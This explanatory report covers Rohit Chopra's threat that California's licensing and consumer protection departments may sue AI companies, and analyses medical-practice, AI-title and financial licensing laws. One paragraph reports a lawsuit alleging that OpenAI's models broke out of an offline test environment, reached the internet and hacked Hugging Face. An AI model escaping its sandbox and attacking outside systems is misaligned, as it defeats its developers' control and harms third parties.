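# California's threat to take AI companies to court under its licensing and consumer protection rules

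## What Chopra said, and the agency he leads

In the United States, the states decide who may work in a licensed profession far more than the federal government does. California licenses doctors, real estate agents and some consumer lenders, and it can punish people who do such work without a licence. Companies now offer artificial intelligence (AI) products that come close to some of this work, such as chatbots that can discuss a user's symptoms or suggest which loan to take. These products raise the questions of whether the company behind them needs a licence and, if software cannot hold one, whether the company is breaking the law.

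On Monday 16 November 2026, Rohit Chopra, secretary of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency (BCSA), told a conference in New York that there is "no AI exception" to state licensing rules, and that his agency is considering court action against companies that break them. The BCSA is a cabinet-level agency that groups the state's licensing and consumer protection departments. It had existed for four and a half months when he spoke. By early December it had not announced a case against any AI company or an investigation of a particular one.

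### The remarks of 16 November

Chopra was speaking at Reuters Momentum AI Finance, a conference on AI in financial services, and Reuters also published the main account of his remarks. Reuters wrote in its headline that violators "will be taken to court", but in the text that the agency was "eyeing the possibility", which means officials had not yet decided. The text deserves more weight because headlines compress. EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026) also describes the agency as only "considering" a lawsuit, but it relies on Reuters for the remarks, so it is not independent confirmation.

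He was firmer about the principle that licensing rules, "from doctors to bankers", cover an activity whether or not a business uses AI to carry it out. Neither account names a company, describes a violation or gives a date for any lawsuit. EconoTimes notes twice in a short article that no company or violation was identified, which seems reasonable because readers could easily mistake the headline for news of a case.

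Chopra also accused AI companies of "weaponizing" consumer data. EconoTimes paraphrased him more mildly, as saying they could collect such data and use it harmfully. He doubted that federal regulators would enforce the law to address AI problems, and he questioned whether the Federal Reserve was assessing the weaknesses that AI might create in the financial system. He had little faith in the industry to police itself, and wanted states to work together on rules.

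Other states are also acting, though nothing public connects them to Chopra's plan. On 3 December, New York's top banking regulator opened an exploratory inquiry into financial services' use of AI agents, software that acts for customers as well as answering questions. Hill (2026) reported in *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* that the regulator may go on to seek new consumer safeguards.

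On the same day as Chopra's threat, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over an incident in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

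Bonta's office is not part of the BCSA, and his complaint alleges failures in safety testing and candour, not licensing violations. The lawsuit is good evidence that California will take a leading AI developer to court, but it is no evidence that Chopra's departments have a case ready. Some earlier suits are closer to Chopra's subject. The Associated Press noted that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, and their complaints include the claim that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice.

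The same Monday was the deadline for the advice on frontier AI safety laws that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested in an order of 18 September. That was a separate effort run by a different agency.

### Licences, boards and court orders

A licence is permission from the state to do work that the law otherwise forbids. The usual argument for requiring one is that customers cannot easily judge a surgeon or a financial adviser, and often discover bad work too late. In a blog post of 31 August, *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians* (2026), Chopra wrote that licences help to create trust, maintain quality and make someone answerable when things go wrong. The last of these matters most for AI because, unlike an AI system, a licensed doctor has a record with the regulator and can lose their livelihood.

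In most professions, a state licensing board decides who gets a licence and disciplines licence holders. The Medical Board of California does this for doctors, but not all of its members are doctors. On 1 December, Newsom appointed the founder and chief executive of a beverage company to the board, according to the recent news listed on the same page as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom appoints former federal regulator Rohit Chopra* (2026).

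Unlicensed practice means doing, or offering to do, work without the licence that the law requires for it. Because the offer alone can be enough, a regulator doesn't always have to wait until a patient is harmed. A related rule, title protection, restricts certain titles, letters and phrases, such as "M.D.", to people who hold the licence. California has already combined the two ideas for AI in health care. In an advisory on rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, the California Board of Psychology said that an AI system violates the rules if it presents itself as a human holder of one of the board's licences or uses titles reserved for them, and that the board treats this as unlicensed practice. The advisory is addressed to people and entities that the board regulates. It is less clear how far the same rules apply to a technology company that has never dealt with a licensing board.

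The state has a powerful tool against a violator that holds a licence, since it can take the licence away. That threat means little to a company that never had one, so the courts matter more in any dispute with an AI developer. A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something or, less often, to do something. Bonta is asking for one against OpenAI. He wants a judge to make the company change how it does business and give up profits from the practices he objects to.

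A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the state without a criminal conviction. The amounts can look small for a large company. Hunton's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* reports that a California law on customer-service chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, and applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Whether such penalties hurt a company depends on how a court counts violations, because a misleading chatbot might count as one violation or as one for every customer it misled.

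### An agency built from older departments

The BCSA is a new agency made up almost entirely of existing parts. Until this year, California had a Business, Consumer Services, and Housing Agency. Newsom's 2025 reorganisation plan replaced it with two agencies, according to FBT Gibbons' *Former CFPB Director Rohit Chopra Sworn in*. A new California Housing and Homelessness Agency took over housing, homelessness and civil rights, and the BCSA took over business regulation and consumer protection. The BCSA began work on 1 July 2026, the day Newsom swore Chopra in.

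Two of its departments matter most for AI. The Department of Consumer Affairs (DCA) houses most of the professional licensing boards, including the Medical Board. The Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) regulates banks, credit unions, financial advisers and other financial companies under state law. The Department of Real Estate is a possible third, since software can now do much of what an agent does for a buyer. The rest of the agency has less to do with chatbots. Its page *About the Business and Consumer Services Agency* lists departments for alcohol and cannabis, an appeals body for each, and the California Horse Racing Board.

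The reorganisation gave the secretary a view across all of this but little direct power over it. Willkie's *California's New Business and Consumer Services Agency* (2026), a law firm's guide for business clients, says that individual departments keep the power to make and enforce rules, that the launch created no new statutory authority, and that the secretary's job is to coordinate and set priorities. The firm expects the DFPI to be the agency's most important enforcement arm. So when Chopra talks about his agency going to court, he means that one of its departments or boards might bring a case under laws it already administers, or that another public lawyer might bring one with their help.

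This constraint separates Chopra's present job from his last one. He previously ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, and could direct its enforcement staff himself. National Law Review's *Rohit Chopra's California Move* observes that he now covers a much wider field but must work through bodies with different legal powers and constituencies, and that his success will depend a good deal on how well he coordinates them. A medical board and a banking department have different habits and different ideas of what counts as an emergency, so getting both to treat AI as a priority will take management before it takes legal work.

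*Governor Newsom swears in Rohit Chopra as Secretary* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) sets three aims for the agency's first year: to protect consumers and help small businesses, to crack down on harmful, anticompetitive and corrupt practices, and to work to ensure that new technologies benefit all Californians. Only the third bears directly on AI, and it reads more like a hope than an enforcement plan. Chopra's August blog post made it more definite.

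### The first weeks

The agency spoke out often in July, according to its list of *Press Releases*. It began on 6 July by urging the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection regulator, to reject a request from the social media company X. X wanted to end a long-standing consent order on data security. A consent order is a settlement that binds a company to certain conduct, usually for years. The BCSA argued that mishandled personal data would expose X's users to fraud. California had no vote in the FTC's decision.

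Ten days later the BCSA warned mortgage companies in Los Angeles that improperly withholding insurance money from homeowners rebuilding after the city's fires might bring enforcement under state and federal consumer protection law. Gibson Dunn's *Rohit Chopra Outlines Enforcement Priorities* (2026) describes this as the agency already using its authority. That description is generous, because a public warning may well change what lenders do but is not an enforcement action. The difference matters when judging the November threat, which is also a public warning.

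On 23 July, in *California's New Agency Will Crack Down on Harmful and Corrupt Practices*, Chopra (2026) asked the public where the agency should look for wrongdoing and promised better ways for consumers, businesses and whistleblowers to report it. He wrote that many of the agency's departments can act against companies that overcharge people illegally or endanger the public, and that in some circumstances they can enforce federal law as well as state law. A serious violator can lose its licence to operate in California. He also said that auditors and inspectors would concentrate on the firms that pose the greatest risk and leave small, low-risk ones alone.

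The post is mostly about hidden fees and kickbacks and does not mention AI, but two of its promises bear on AI companies. The first is to go after the largest risks, which suggests a focus on large developers more than on a clinic with a chatbot on its website. The second is to work closely with other states to step up scrutiny of possibly unlawful practices. Chopra's November talk of states acting together extended this idea, though in July he meant enforcing existing laws and by November he was talking about rules.

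Some of the departments had gone beyond issuing warnings. A new licensing requirement for businesses that deal in digital financial assets took effect on 1 July, and by early August the DFPI had pursued an unlicensed operator of cryptocurrency kiosks, according to Willkie. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a BCSA department will act against a technology business for lacking a licence, at least where the legislature has written a licensing law for that kind of business.

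### The inquiry of 31 August

The legal idea behind the November remarks first appeared in the blog post of 31 August. Chopra wrote that many of the agency's licence holders use software and devices to supplement the work of a skilled professional, but that consumers increasingly have to deal in daily life with a chatbot or other technology that imitates a human being. When a professional uses such tools, a licensed person is in charge and the board knows where to find them, but there may be no such person behind a chatbot.

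He then announced that the BCSA would investigate how businesses use new technologies, including whether certain uses "may violate prohibitions on unlicensed practice of medicine or another profession." He also said that technology can bring scams, higher prices, exploitation of personal data and weaker security. The agency would work with other state bodies in sectors such as health care and housing, he said.

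*California Tests Whether AI Can Cross Professional Licensing Lines* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, treated the announcement as a sign of a potentially far-reaching approach to policing AI. A note in the National Law Review was more reserved, saying that the announcement created no new legal requirements and that the agency had not announced any specific rules or enforcement initiatives with it. The note still advised financial firms to review how they use AI with customers.

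Both readings can be right. The post did not change the law, but Chopra's theory, if it holds, does not require a change. Separate laws already prohibit unlicensed practice in each licensed profession, and each could apply to a product that nobody had in mind when the legislature passed it. The effect would be far-reaching, and companies could not wait for a new bill to pass before complying.

When the blog post appeared in August, the agency was examining whether some uses of technology might be unlawful. Eleven weeks later, at the November conference in New York, it was considering lawsuits over conduct that breaks the rules. The stronger tone could mean that the agency has found something in its inquiry. It could equally mean that Chopra wanted the attention of an audience from the financial industry. The agency has published no findings from the inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell.

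### Chopra's career and an older slogan

Chopra has spent most of his career as a federal regulator. After two years at the consulting firm McKinsey, he joined the CFPB in 2010, became its student loan ombudsman, and later worked briefly as an adviser at the Department of Education. President Trump nominated him to the FTC in 2017, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously. He served there from 2018 to 2021, then returned to the CFPB as director under President Biden. Under him the bureau recovered nearly $10 billion in refunds and penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Taps Former CFPB Chief for California Consumer Watchdog* (2026) notes that Trump fired him in 2025. Before Newsom announced his appointment on 12 May 2026, Chopra had a fellowship at Harvard and led a consumer protection working group for the Democratic Attorneys General Association, so he arrived in Sacramento knowing many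 of the state officials he now wants to work with.

Chopra's record suggests that his November remark was serious. He has pushed hard as a regulator, and has sometimes lost. As CFPB director he finalised a rule that would have cut credit card late fees at large issuers from $32 to $8, but a federal court threw it out before it took effect. At the FTC he objected to settlements in which companies paid nothing and admitted nothing. Gibson Dunn notes that he also supported orders that made companies destroy algorithms they had built on unlawfully collected data. That is about as severe a remedy as a regulator can seek against a software business.

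Chopra and other regulators had made similar remarks before. In April 2023 he and the heads of three other federal enforcement bodies issued a joint statement on discrimination by automated systems. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said on that occasion that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". That September, the CFPB issued guidance telling lenders that they must give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons, even when a complicated algorithm makes the decision. Chopra said there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence". Khan repeated her line in September 2024 when the FTC announced a group of cases over AI products, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

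The FTC accused DoNotPay of deceptive advertising, not unlicensed practice of law, because the company claimed its service could substitute for a human lawyer without having tested whether it could. The product sounds like a textbook example of unlicensed practice, but the FTC does not license lawyers, and a deception case let it avoid the question of whether software can practise law.

Chopra's California version of the slogan raises that kind of question. It was clear who had to obey the 2023 guidance. A bank that refuses a loan is a lender, whatever software it used to decide, and the only dispute was whether the software's complexity excused the bank from explaining its decision. A bank that uses AI in California today is in much the same position, so for banks "no AI exception" is close to a statement of the obvious. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is in a different position.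 It holds no medical licence and may never have claimed to practise medicine. Before considering any exception, a court would have to decide whether answering a stranger's question about chest pain counts as practising medicine and, if so, who is practising it.

### A new governor in January

Chopra may not have long to act on his threat, because the administration he belongs to had seven weeks left when he spoke. Newsom could not seek a third term, and on 3 November, two weeks before the New York conference, Californians elected Xavier Becerra to succeed him. Becerra takes office on 4 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov.-elect Xavier Becerra names transition team* (2026).

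By early December there was no public word on whether Chopra would stay. New governors usually choose their own cabinet, and Becerra has given few hints about policy. Jefferson Public Radio's *New governor begins the 'Becerra era' by making nice with Capitol Democrats* (2026) describes him as evading specifics, while counting reining in AI among the mandates that voters gave Democrats at the election. Becerra's background suggests some sympathy for Chopra's approach. The Associated Press' *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor's race, defeating Republican Steve Hilton* recounts that he, a fellow Democrat, has been California's attorney general and the federal health secretary, so he has experience with consumer lawsuits and health regulation. His transition team includes several people from Newsom's circle. One of them, Nicole Elliott, is directing the review of state agencies.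 Newsom had earlier put her in charge of the Department of Cannabis Control, now part of the BCSA.

On 25 November, Newsom named a special adviser at the BCSA and a senior deputy commissioner at the DFPI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Announces Seven Appointments, Including Financial Services and Teacher Credentialing Posts* (2026). Neither appointment has any announced connection with AI.

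If Chopra does leave, the legal position of AI companies will hardly change, because he never held the enforcement powers. The Medical Board and the DFPI will have the same statutes in January as in November, and either could continue an open case under a new secretary. His departure might remove the pressure from above to use old licensing laws against new products, since that pressure has so far come mainly from him.

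## When a health chatbot needs a licence it cannot have

In California, practising medicine without a licence and calling yourself a doctor without one are separate offences, under sections 2052 and 2054 respectively of the state's Business and Professions Code. The code has similar rules for nurses, psychologists, dentists and others. A chatbot could get its company into trouble under section 2052 by telling a user that she has pneumonia, even if it never pretended to be anything but software, or under section 2054 by introducing itself as a physician, even if it then gave only harmless advice. Since January the rules on titles have explicitly covered AI. Most of the legal doubt about chatbots concerns the rules on practice, which contain no reference to AI.

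### What counts as practising medicine

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* describes two ways that a person without a valid certificate can commit the offence of unlicensed practice. The first is to practise, attempt to practise or advertise a way of treating the sick. The second covers anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" any person's physical or mental condition. Either can bring a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both.

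The two halves overlap for historical reasons. In 1908 the California Supreme Court decided that practising medicine meant doing it as a business or for payment, which excluded someone who occasionally suggested a remedy for free. The legislature rewrote the law in 1913 and added the words about diagnosing and treating. Deukmejian and Johnson (1979) concluded in *Assistance with Nonprescription Pregnancy Testing*, a formal opinion from the state attorney general's office, that lawmakers had wanted to cover those isolated acts too. So a chatbot company gains little by arguing that its service is free or that most of its users want help with something else.

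Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038* defines "diagnosis" broadly, to include any attempt, by any method or device, paid or free, to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. The definition also covers using a machine to make a diagnosis and telling the person the conclusion. The legislature added machines in 1951. It also exempted devices that measure height and weight, which suggests how broadly the wording would otherwise apply. Software that asks about symptoms and then names an illness fits this definition fairly easily.

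"Treatment" is vaguer, because section 2052 does not define it. A California Attorney General opinion on physical therapists counts treatment as a separate part of medical practice, alongside diagnosis and prescription, so a chatbot's advice on treatment could count as practising medicine even if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The opinion also relied on an earlier one, under which people without a licence may use and apply a medical education but may not recommend or direct the treatment of "any individual person". This is about the clearest line California has between health information and medical practice. Under it, someone without a licence may explain how doctors treat depression but may not tell a particular person how to treat hers.

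The 1979 opinion was about pregnancy tests. A counselling organisation wanted its unlicensed staff to help women use tests like those sold over the counter, and to tell them the results. Deukmejian and Johnson concluded that a woman who tests herself at home commits no offence. They reasoned that the legislature had never meant to forbid self-diagnosis, and that people had long bought thermometers for that purpose. A counsellor could also explain in general how the tests work, but one who interpreted a particular woman's test for her would be making a diagnosis and would need a licence.

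Both sides of a chatbot case could use this reasoning. The company would compare its product to the thermometer, since the user supplies the facts and decides what to do about them. The regulator would compare it to the counsellor, because the software tells the user what the facts mean. The regulator's comparison seems closer when a chatbot names a condition, because a thermometer only gives a number and leaves its owner to interpret it. But a chatbot hardly seems to be diagnosing anything if it only repeats what a leaflet would contain. Courts do not have to follow an attorney general's opinion, though, and this one is nearly 50 years old.

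### The company behind the software

Nobody can prosecute a chatbot, so a case would have to be against a company. Section 2052 applies to any "person", and Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) shows that the medical chapter defined that word to include corporations. A company can therefore commit the offence, but it cannot get the licence that would make its conduct legal. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on AI in clinics, only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine in the state, and AI may not. Section 2400 of the code denies corporations any professional rights, privileges or powers.

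A developer in this position can either change what the product tells people or put a licensed doctor in charge. The Medical Board of California accepts that doctors may use AI in their work, and that they need not see a patient in person or even in real time if the care meets the usual professional standard. So the same sentence from the same model could be lawful to give one patient and unlawful to give another, depending on whether a doctor had taken responsibility for it.

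It is still uncertain whether a company "diagnoses" anyone when its software writes the words. Arguably the company does, because it designed the system, runs it and earns money from it, and the definition of diagnosis already covers machines. But nobody at the company read the user's message or made any decision about her. The wording on machines also refers to using them "for the purpose of making a diagnosis", which helps the developer of a general-purpose chatbot with many other uses much more than a company selling a symptom checker.

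Section 2052 also punishes anyone who aids or abets unlicensed practice, but this requires somebody else who commits the offence. Software is not a person, and a user who diagnoses herself is doing nothing illegal, so the provision is hard to use against a company that deals directly with the public. It is easier to use against a developer that supplies a model to another company, which then uses it to build an AI doctor.

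The Medical Board's statement that AI may not practise medicine is its interpretation of the statute it enforces. A judge would give that interpretation some weight, but would still have to decide what the AI company itself had done.

### What AB 489 added

Counsel Stack's *California § 2054* gives the current rule on medical titles. A person without a medical licence commits a misdemeanour by using "doctor", "physician", "Dr.", "M.D." or similar terms on a sign, business card or letterhead or in an advertisement, or by otherwise claiming to be a physician. The rule exempts medical graduates in training, members of other licensed professions whose own rules allow the title, and people who use "Dr." without claiming to practise medicine.

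The list of signs and letterheads comes from a time when someone posing as a doctor needed an office. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, updates the rule for AI. Its final text, in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), adds two sections to the code. Section 4999.8 defines terms, most importantly "health care profession", which means any profession that the state licenses or regulates under the healing arts division of the code. Section 4999.9 contains the rules.

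Subdivision (b) of section 4999.9 makes the division's existing rules against falsely implying that one holds a licence, including section 2054, enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the forbidden words in its "advertising or functionality". It adds no new words to those already forbidden. Both the company that makes a model and the business that offers it to patients can be liable.

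The bill does not define "advertising or functionality". Advertising presumably means how a company markets the product. Functionality must mean something more, most naturally what the product does in use, including the name on the screen and the sentences it produces. On that reading, a company could break the law through something its chatbot wrote mid-conversation, even if its marketing complied. The bill has no exception for fiction or for a user who asked the chatbot to play a doctor.

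Subdivision (c) goes a little further by prohibiting any term or phrase in an AI product that implies that a licensed human is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments. The bill's author had in mind cases like a "nurse advice" chat window with no nurse behind it. Subdivision (c) may not apply to a product called "Robot MD", because no sensible customer would think a human was behind it, but the letters "M.D." could still violate section 2054 through subdivision (b).

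Subdivision (d) makes each use of a prohibited term a separate violation, and a popular product can repeat a term millions of times. AB 489 sets no penalty of its own, so the size of any penalty depends on the older laws it extends.

Subdivision (a) gives jurisdiction to "the appropriate" licensing board. A chatbot posing as a physician falls under the Medical Board and one posing as a psychologist under the Board of Psychology, so a company whose characters claim several professions could face several boards. Each board may ask a court for an injunction. It first needs approval from the director of consumer affairs, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* of AB 489. The director's department is part of Chopra's agency.

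### Disclaimers and characters

Lawmakers had a real product in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) describes a character called "Therapist" on Character.AI, a chatbot platform that Pennsylvania has since sued. The character told users it was a licensed and certified counsellor. Members of the California Psychological Association tried a similar bot and found that it responded badly to signs of suicidal thinking and to threats of violence. A small line at the bottom of the screen warned that the character was AI and that users should treat what it said as fiction, but the association thought this was far from enough.

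An older opinion from the California Attorney General gives disclaimers some support. It concluded that acupuncturists could put "M.D." in their advertising if further information removed the implication that they were licensed physicians. An AI company could rely on the same principle, but a line of small print may not remove the implication if a chatbot character has spent an hour claiming to be qualified.

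Such characters are still online despite AB 489. In August, seven months after the law took effect, a reporter easily found a chatbot named "Psychologist", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026). It described itself as an expert in empathy and carried the same warning. It is unclear whether this chatbot breaks the law. "Psychologist" is a licensed title, but the chatbot did not claim to hold a licence, and a company would argue that the warning was enough to keep it within the law.

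### What the boards have done

The Medical Board's staff thought AB 489 changed little, because the Medical Practice Act already prohibited the conduct and the board could already act against it. The Assembly committee saw a gap, because existing law did not explicitly prohibit AI from impersonating medical professionals. If the staff are right, Chopra's "no AI exception" already held for medical titles before AB 489, and the bill would mainly spare the board from having to argue the point in court.

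The staff planned to run newsletter articles about the law and to add a code to the board's computer system for tracking complaints about AI, which they expected to have ready in January 2026. They warned that the law might lead to more complaints, but could not estimate how many. The board also tells consumers to check that anyone treating them online holds a current licence, and to file a complaint if a person or an AI system is impersonating a health professional.

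No count of AI complaints appears to be public. According to the health law firm Hooper Lundy, the board received 9,707 complaints of all kinds in the financial year 2024–25, before AB 489 took effect, and referred 1,012 of them for further investigation. A few dozen complaints about chatbots would be a small part of that workload.

Money may also matter. The firm reports that the board spent about $77.6 million that year, a little under half of it on enforcement. Staff assessing this year's bill on AI in clinics expected the ordinary costs to be minor but said an injunction case could bring major litigation costs. Their assessment covered only that bill, but suing a leading AI developer under any of these laws would be expensive for a body that mostly disciplines individual doctors.

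The Board of Psychology reads AB 489 more broadly than the text seems to support. In its advisory, the board counts as forbidden any "clinical terminology" that could lead a consumer to believe an AI system is acting as a licensed psychologist. The statute concerns terms that imply a licence or a licensed human, and many clinical terms imply neither. The board also treats using a protected title as unlicensed practice, although the code makes these separate offences for medicine. Its investigators may examine chatbots, websites and telehealth platforms, and the board can respond with cease-and-desist letters, citations or formal discipline.

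Psychologists who use AI have the clearest duties under the advisory. They must check anything the software produces and label it as AI-generated. If they fail to supervise the software, they may face allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice.

### Two laws that start in January

Newsom signed two more health care bills, AB 1979 and SB 503, on 30 September 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026). The ban in AB 1979 is narrower than the general ban on AI practising medicine that summaries of the bill can suggest.

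The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars a health facility, clinic or doctor's office from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" for which the law requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. It must also take reasonable steps to keep a licensed professional free to exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Reminders, record updates and similar messages are exempt if they involve no professional judgment. These rules do not apply to a technology company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. The main rule for such a company is still section 2052, and AB 1979 does not help interpret it because it does not list the functions that need a licence.

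The Medical Board and its osteopathic counterpart have jurisdiction over doctors who break these rules. If a violation is also unlicensed practice, the appropriate board can seek an injunction. Holland & Knight calls violations "unprofessional conduct", but the section as enacted does not use that phrase.

The part of AB 1979 that applies to consumer companies is about privacy. From January, a business must follow the state's medical confidentiality law if it offers consumers a "health care chatbot" for managing their health information, or for diagnosis or treatment. A product counts as a health care chatbot only if it gives human-like replies, uses the consumer's health information to support a health service, and is marketed as supporting health services. A general chatbot that isn't marketed this way may not be covered, even if thousands of people tell it about their illnesses every day.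 Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, was worried about products such as ChatGPT and Copilot offering to connect to people's medical records, which looks a lot like marketing a health service.

A company that breaks the confidentiality law faces its penalties, and a violation that causes economic loss or personal injury can be a misdemeanour. But AB 1979 treats the company as a health care provider only for confidentiality purposes, so that label could not serve as a board's proof that the company practises medicine or as the company's licence.

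SB 503 deals with bias in systems that help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) requires developers and the clinics that use their systems to make reasonable efforts to identify those likely to harm patients because of characteristics such as race or sex. Developers must try to reduce the risk and must give clinics documentation on training data, testing and known limits. Clinics must monitor the systems they use. The law does not designate an enforcer and, like the clinical rules in AB 1979, does not cover a chatbot that only consumers use.

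Putting a doctor in charge is a legal safeguard, but there is some evidence that it does not always prevent medical errors. Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

Health companies fought AB 1979 much harder than AB 489. Limiting what a hospital's software may do is a much greater burden than no longer calling the software a nurse. AB 489 had no registered opposition, and Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, supported it. More than 30 organisations, including Kaiser, opposed AB 1979 or asked for amendments, although the Medical Board notes that its list may predate the latest changes. Writing for the hospitals' association, Farouk (2026) argued in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI tools detect illness earlier and leave clinicians more time. The nurses' union behind the bill wanted patient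 care decisions to stay with licensed professionals. Lawmakers dropped an earlier provision that would have barred clinical decisions based solely on a system's output.

### The vetoed therapy bill

The legislature also tried to stop AI companies from offering psychotherapy. SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and required a licensed professional to review therapeutic decisions that AI produced. Chatbots could have communicated therapeutically with patients only if the federal Food and Drug Administration had cleared them. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026).

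Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* quotes his complaint that it would "limit a clinician's use of tools", for example by requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. He invited a narrower version, and Padilla plans to try again in the session that opens on 7 December.

The veto left section 2052 unchanged, and that section covers mental as well as physical conditions. The legislature passed AB 489 even though the Medical Board's staff thought it repeated existing law. That weakens one argument an AI company might make, that nobody would have written SB 903 if existing law already banned chatbot therapy.

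Clinicians supported SB 903 partly for safety and partly to protect their jobs. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads an association of behavioural health providers, told lawmakers that chatbots can give wrong information or mishandle a crisis. TechNet, a technology trade group, replied that every county in California is short of behavioural health workers, and that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that get patients into care faster. Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* concedes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

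TechNet was mostly defending software in clinics, but the shortage is also a reason not to read section 2052 broadly. If any reply about a user's own symptoms could be a crime, a cautious developer would make its chatbot refuse to discuss them. This would hurt people without a good doctor most, because they might lose their only free source of advice that takes account of their situation.

How much they would lose is hard to measure. The Assembly committee cites a trial at Dartmouth College with 210 people, in which users of a chatbot called Therabot reported a 51% reduction in symptoms of depression and 31% in anxiety. The committee cautioned that the sample was small and that participants reported their own symptoms. Therabot was a research product for mental health, so its results are weak evidence of the benefits of a general chatbot, and even weaker evidence of the benefits of a character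 on an entertainment site.

### One user and three replies

Suppose a woman in Fresno tells a general-purpose chatbot that for three weeks she has slept badly, enjoyed nothing and struggled to concentrate. She asks what is wrong. The chatbot might describe depression in general terms, list the usual treatments and suggest that she see a doctor. It might instead tell her that she has major depression and should start a particular antidepressant at a stated dose. Or it might give only the general information but introduce itself as a licensed California doctor. The table shows how the main rules apply to each reply, and the last column shows how they apply if a clinic has put the same chatbot on its own website.

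| Reply | Unlicensed practice (section 2052) | False title (section 2054 and AB 489) | If a clinic uses it from January 2027 (AB 1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Probably lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Probably a violation, if a court finds that the company is the one diagnosing | Lawful, if the chatbot uses no protected title | Violation by the clinic, unless a clinician makes the decision |
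| Claim to be a doctor | Possible violation, because a person can break the law by claiming to practise | Violation, unless other information removes the implication | Lawful under AB 1979, but the title rules apply to the clinic too |

The general reply is safest when it would read the same for anyone who asked, and becomes less safe as the chatbot tailors it. If the chatbot lists the three symptoms the woman mentioned and says they are "consistent with depression", it has not quite told her that she is ill, but she will probably take it that way. Many real answers are similarly ambiguous, and neither the statute nor the 1979 opinion settles how to treat them. A company might also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects such answers.

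The diagnosis is the best test of Chopra's theory. It concerns one person, names a disorder and directs treatment, and it does not matter that she paid nothing. A human doctor would have to conduct an appropriate examination before prescribing the same drug. The company would answer that none of its staff diagnosed anybody, and that she still cannot buy the antidepressant without a real prescription. The second point is weaker, since section 2052 covers diagnosis even if no treatment follows.

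From January, if the company markets the chatbot for health, the confidentiality rules in AB 1979 will cover what the woman has told it, whichever reply she gets. SB 503 would apply only if a clinic used the system to help its staff make decisions about her care. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must already include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

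A chatbot posing as a doctor would be the easiest case for a licensing board to bring, because the board would not have to prove that the advice was wrong or that it amounted to a diagnosis. A saved copy of the conversation might be most of the evidence. The company's best defence would be a prominent notice that the user was talking to software, or proof that the user had asked it to play a doctor. AB 489 makes no allowance for role-play, so a court would have to decide whether a title the user requested still implies that a licensed doctor is giving the advice.

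## Licences for lending, investment advice and real estate

Companies can get most financial licences, though not medical ones. An AI company that wants to arrange loans in California can apply to the DFPI. According to the DFPI's *California Finance Lenders License*, a broker of loans other than home loans needs a net worth of $25,000 and a surety bond (a guarantee, usually from an insurer) for the same amount. A broker of home loans needs a net worth of $50,000. A large AI developer could easily meet these requirements, so most disputes in finance will be about whether a product does work that needs a licence.

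Payment also matters more than it does in medicine. A chatbot company might break section 2052 by diagnosing someone for free, but most financial licences apply only to people in business, and several apply only to those who receive compensation.

### What triggers a licence

The table gives the main triggers in simplified form. Securities are investments such as shares and bonds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal regulator of investment markets.

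| Activity | What triggers the licence | What an AI product would have to do | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Taking deposits from the public | Hold users' savings in accounts at the company itself | DFPI |
| Lending | Making consumer or commercial loans as a business | Lend the company's own money | DFPI |
| Loan brokering | Negotiating a finance lender's loans, or otherwise acting as a broker for them | Find borrowers for a lender, or bargain over terms | DFPI |
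| Money transmission | Receiving money in order to send it to someone else | Take a user's money into the company's hands and pass it on | DFPI |
| Investment advice | Advising others about securities, as a business and for compensation | Tell paying users which securities to buy, or choose for them | DFPI or SEC |
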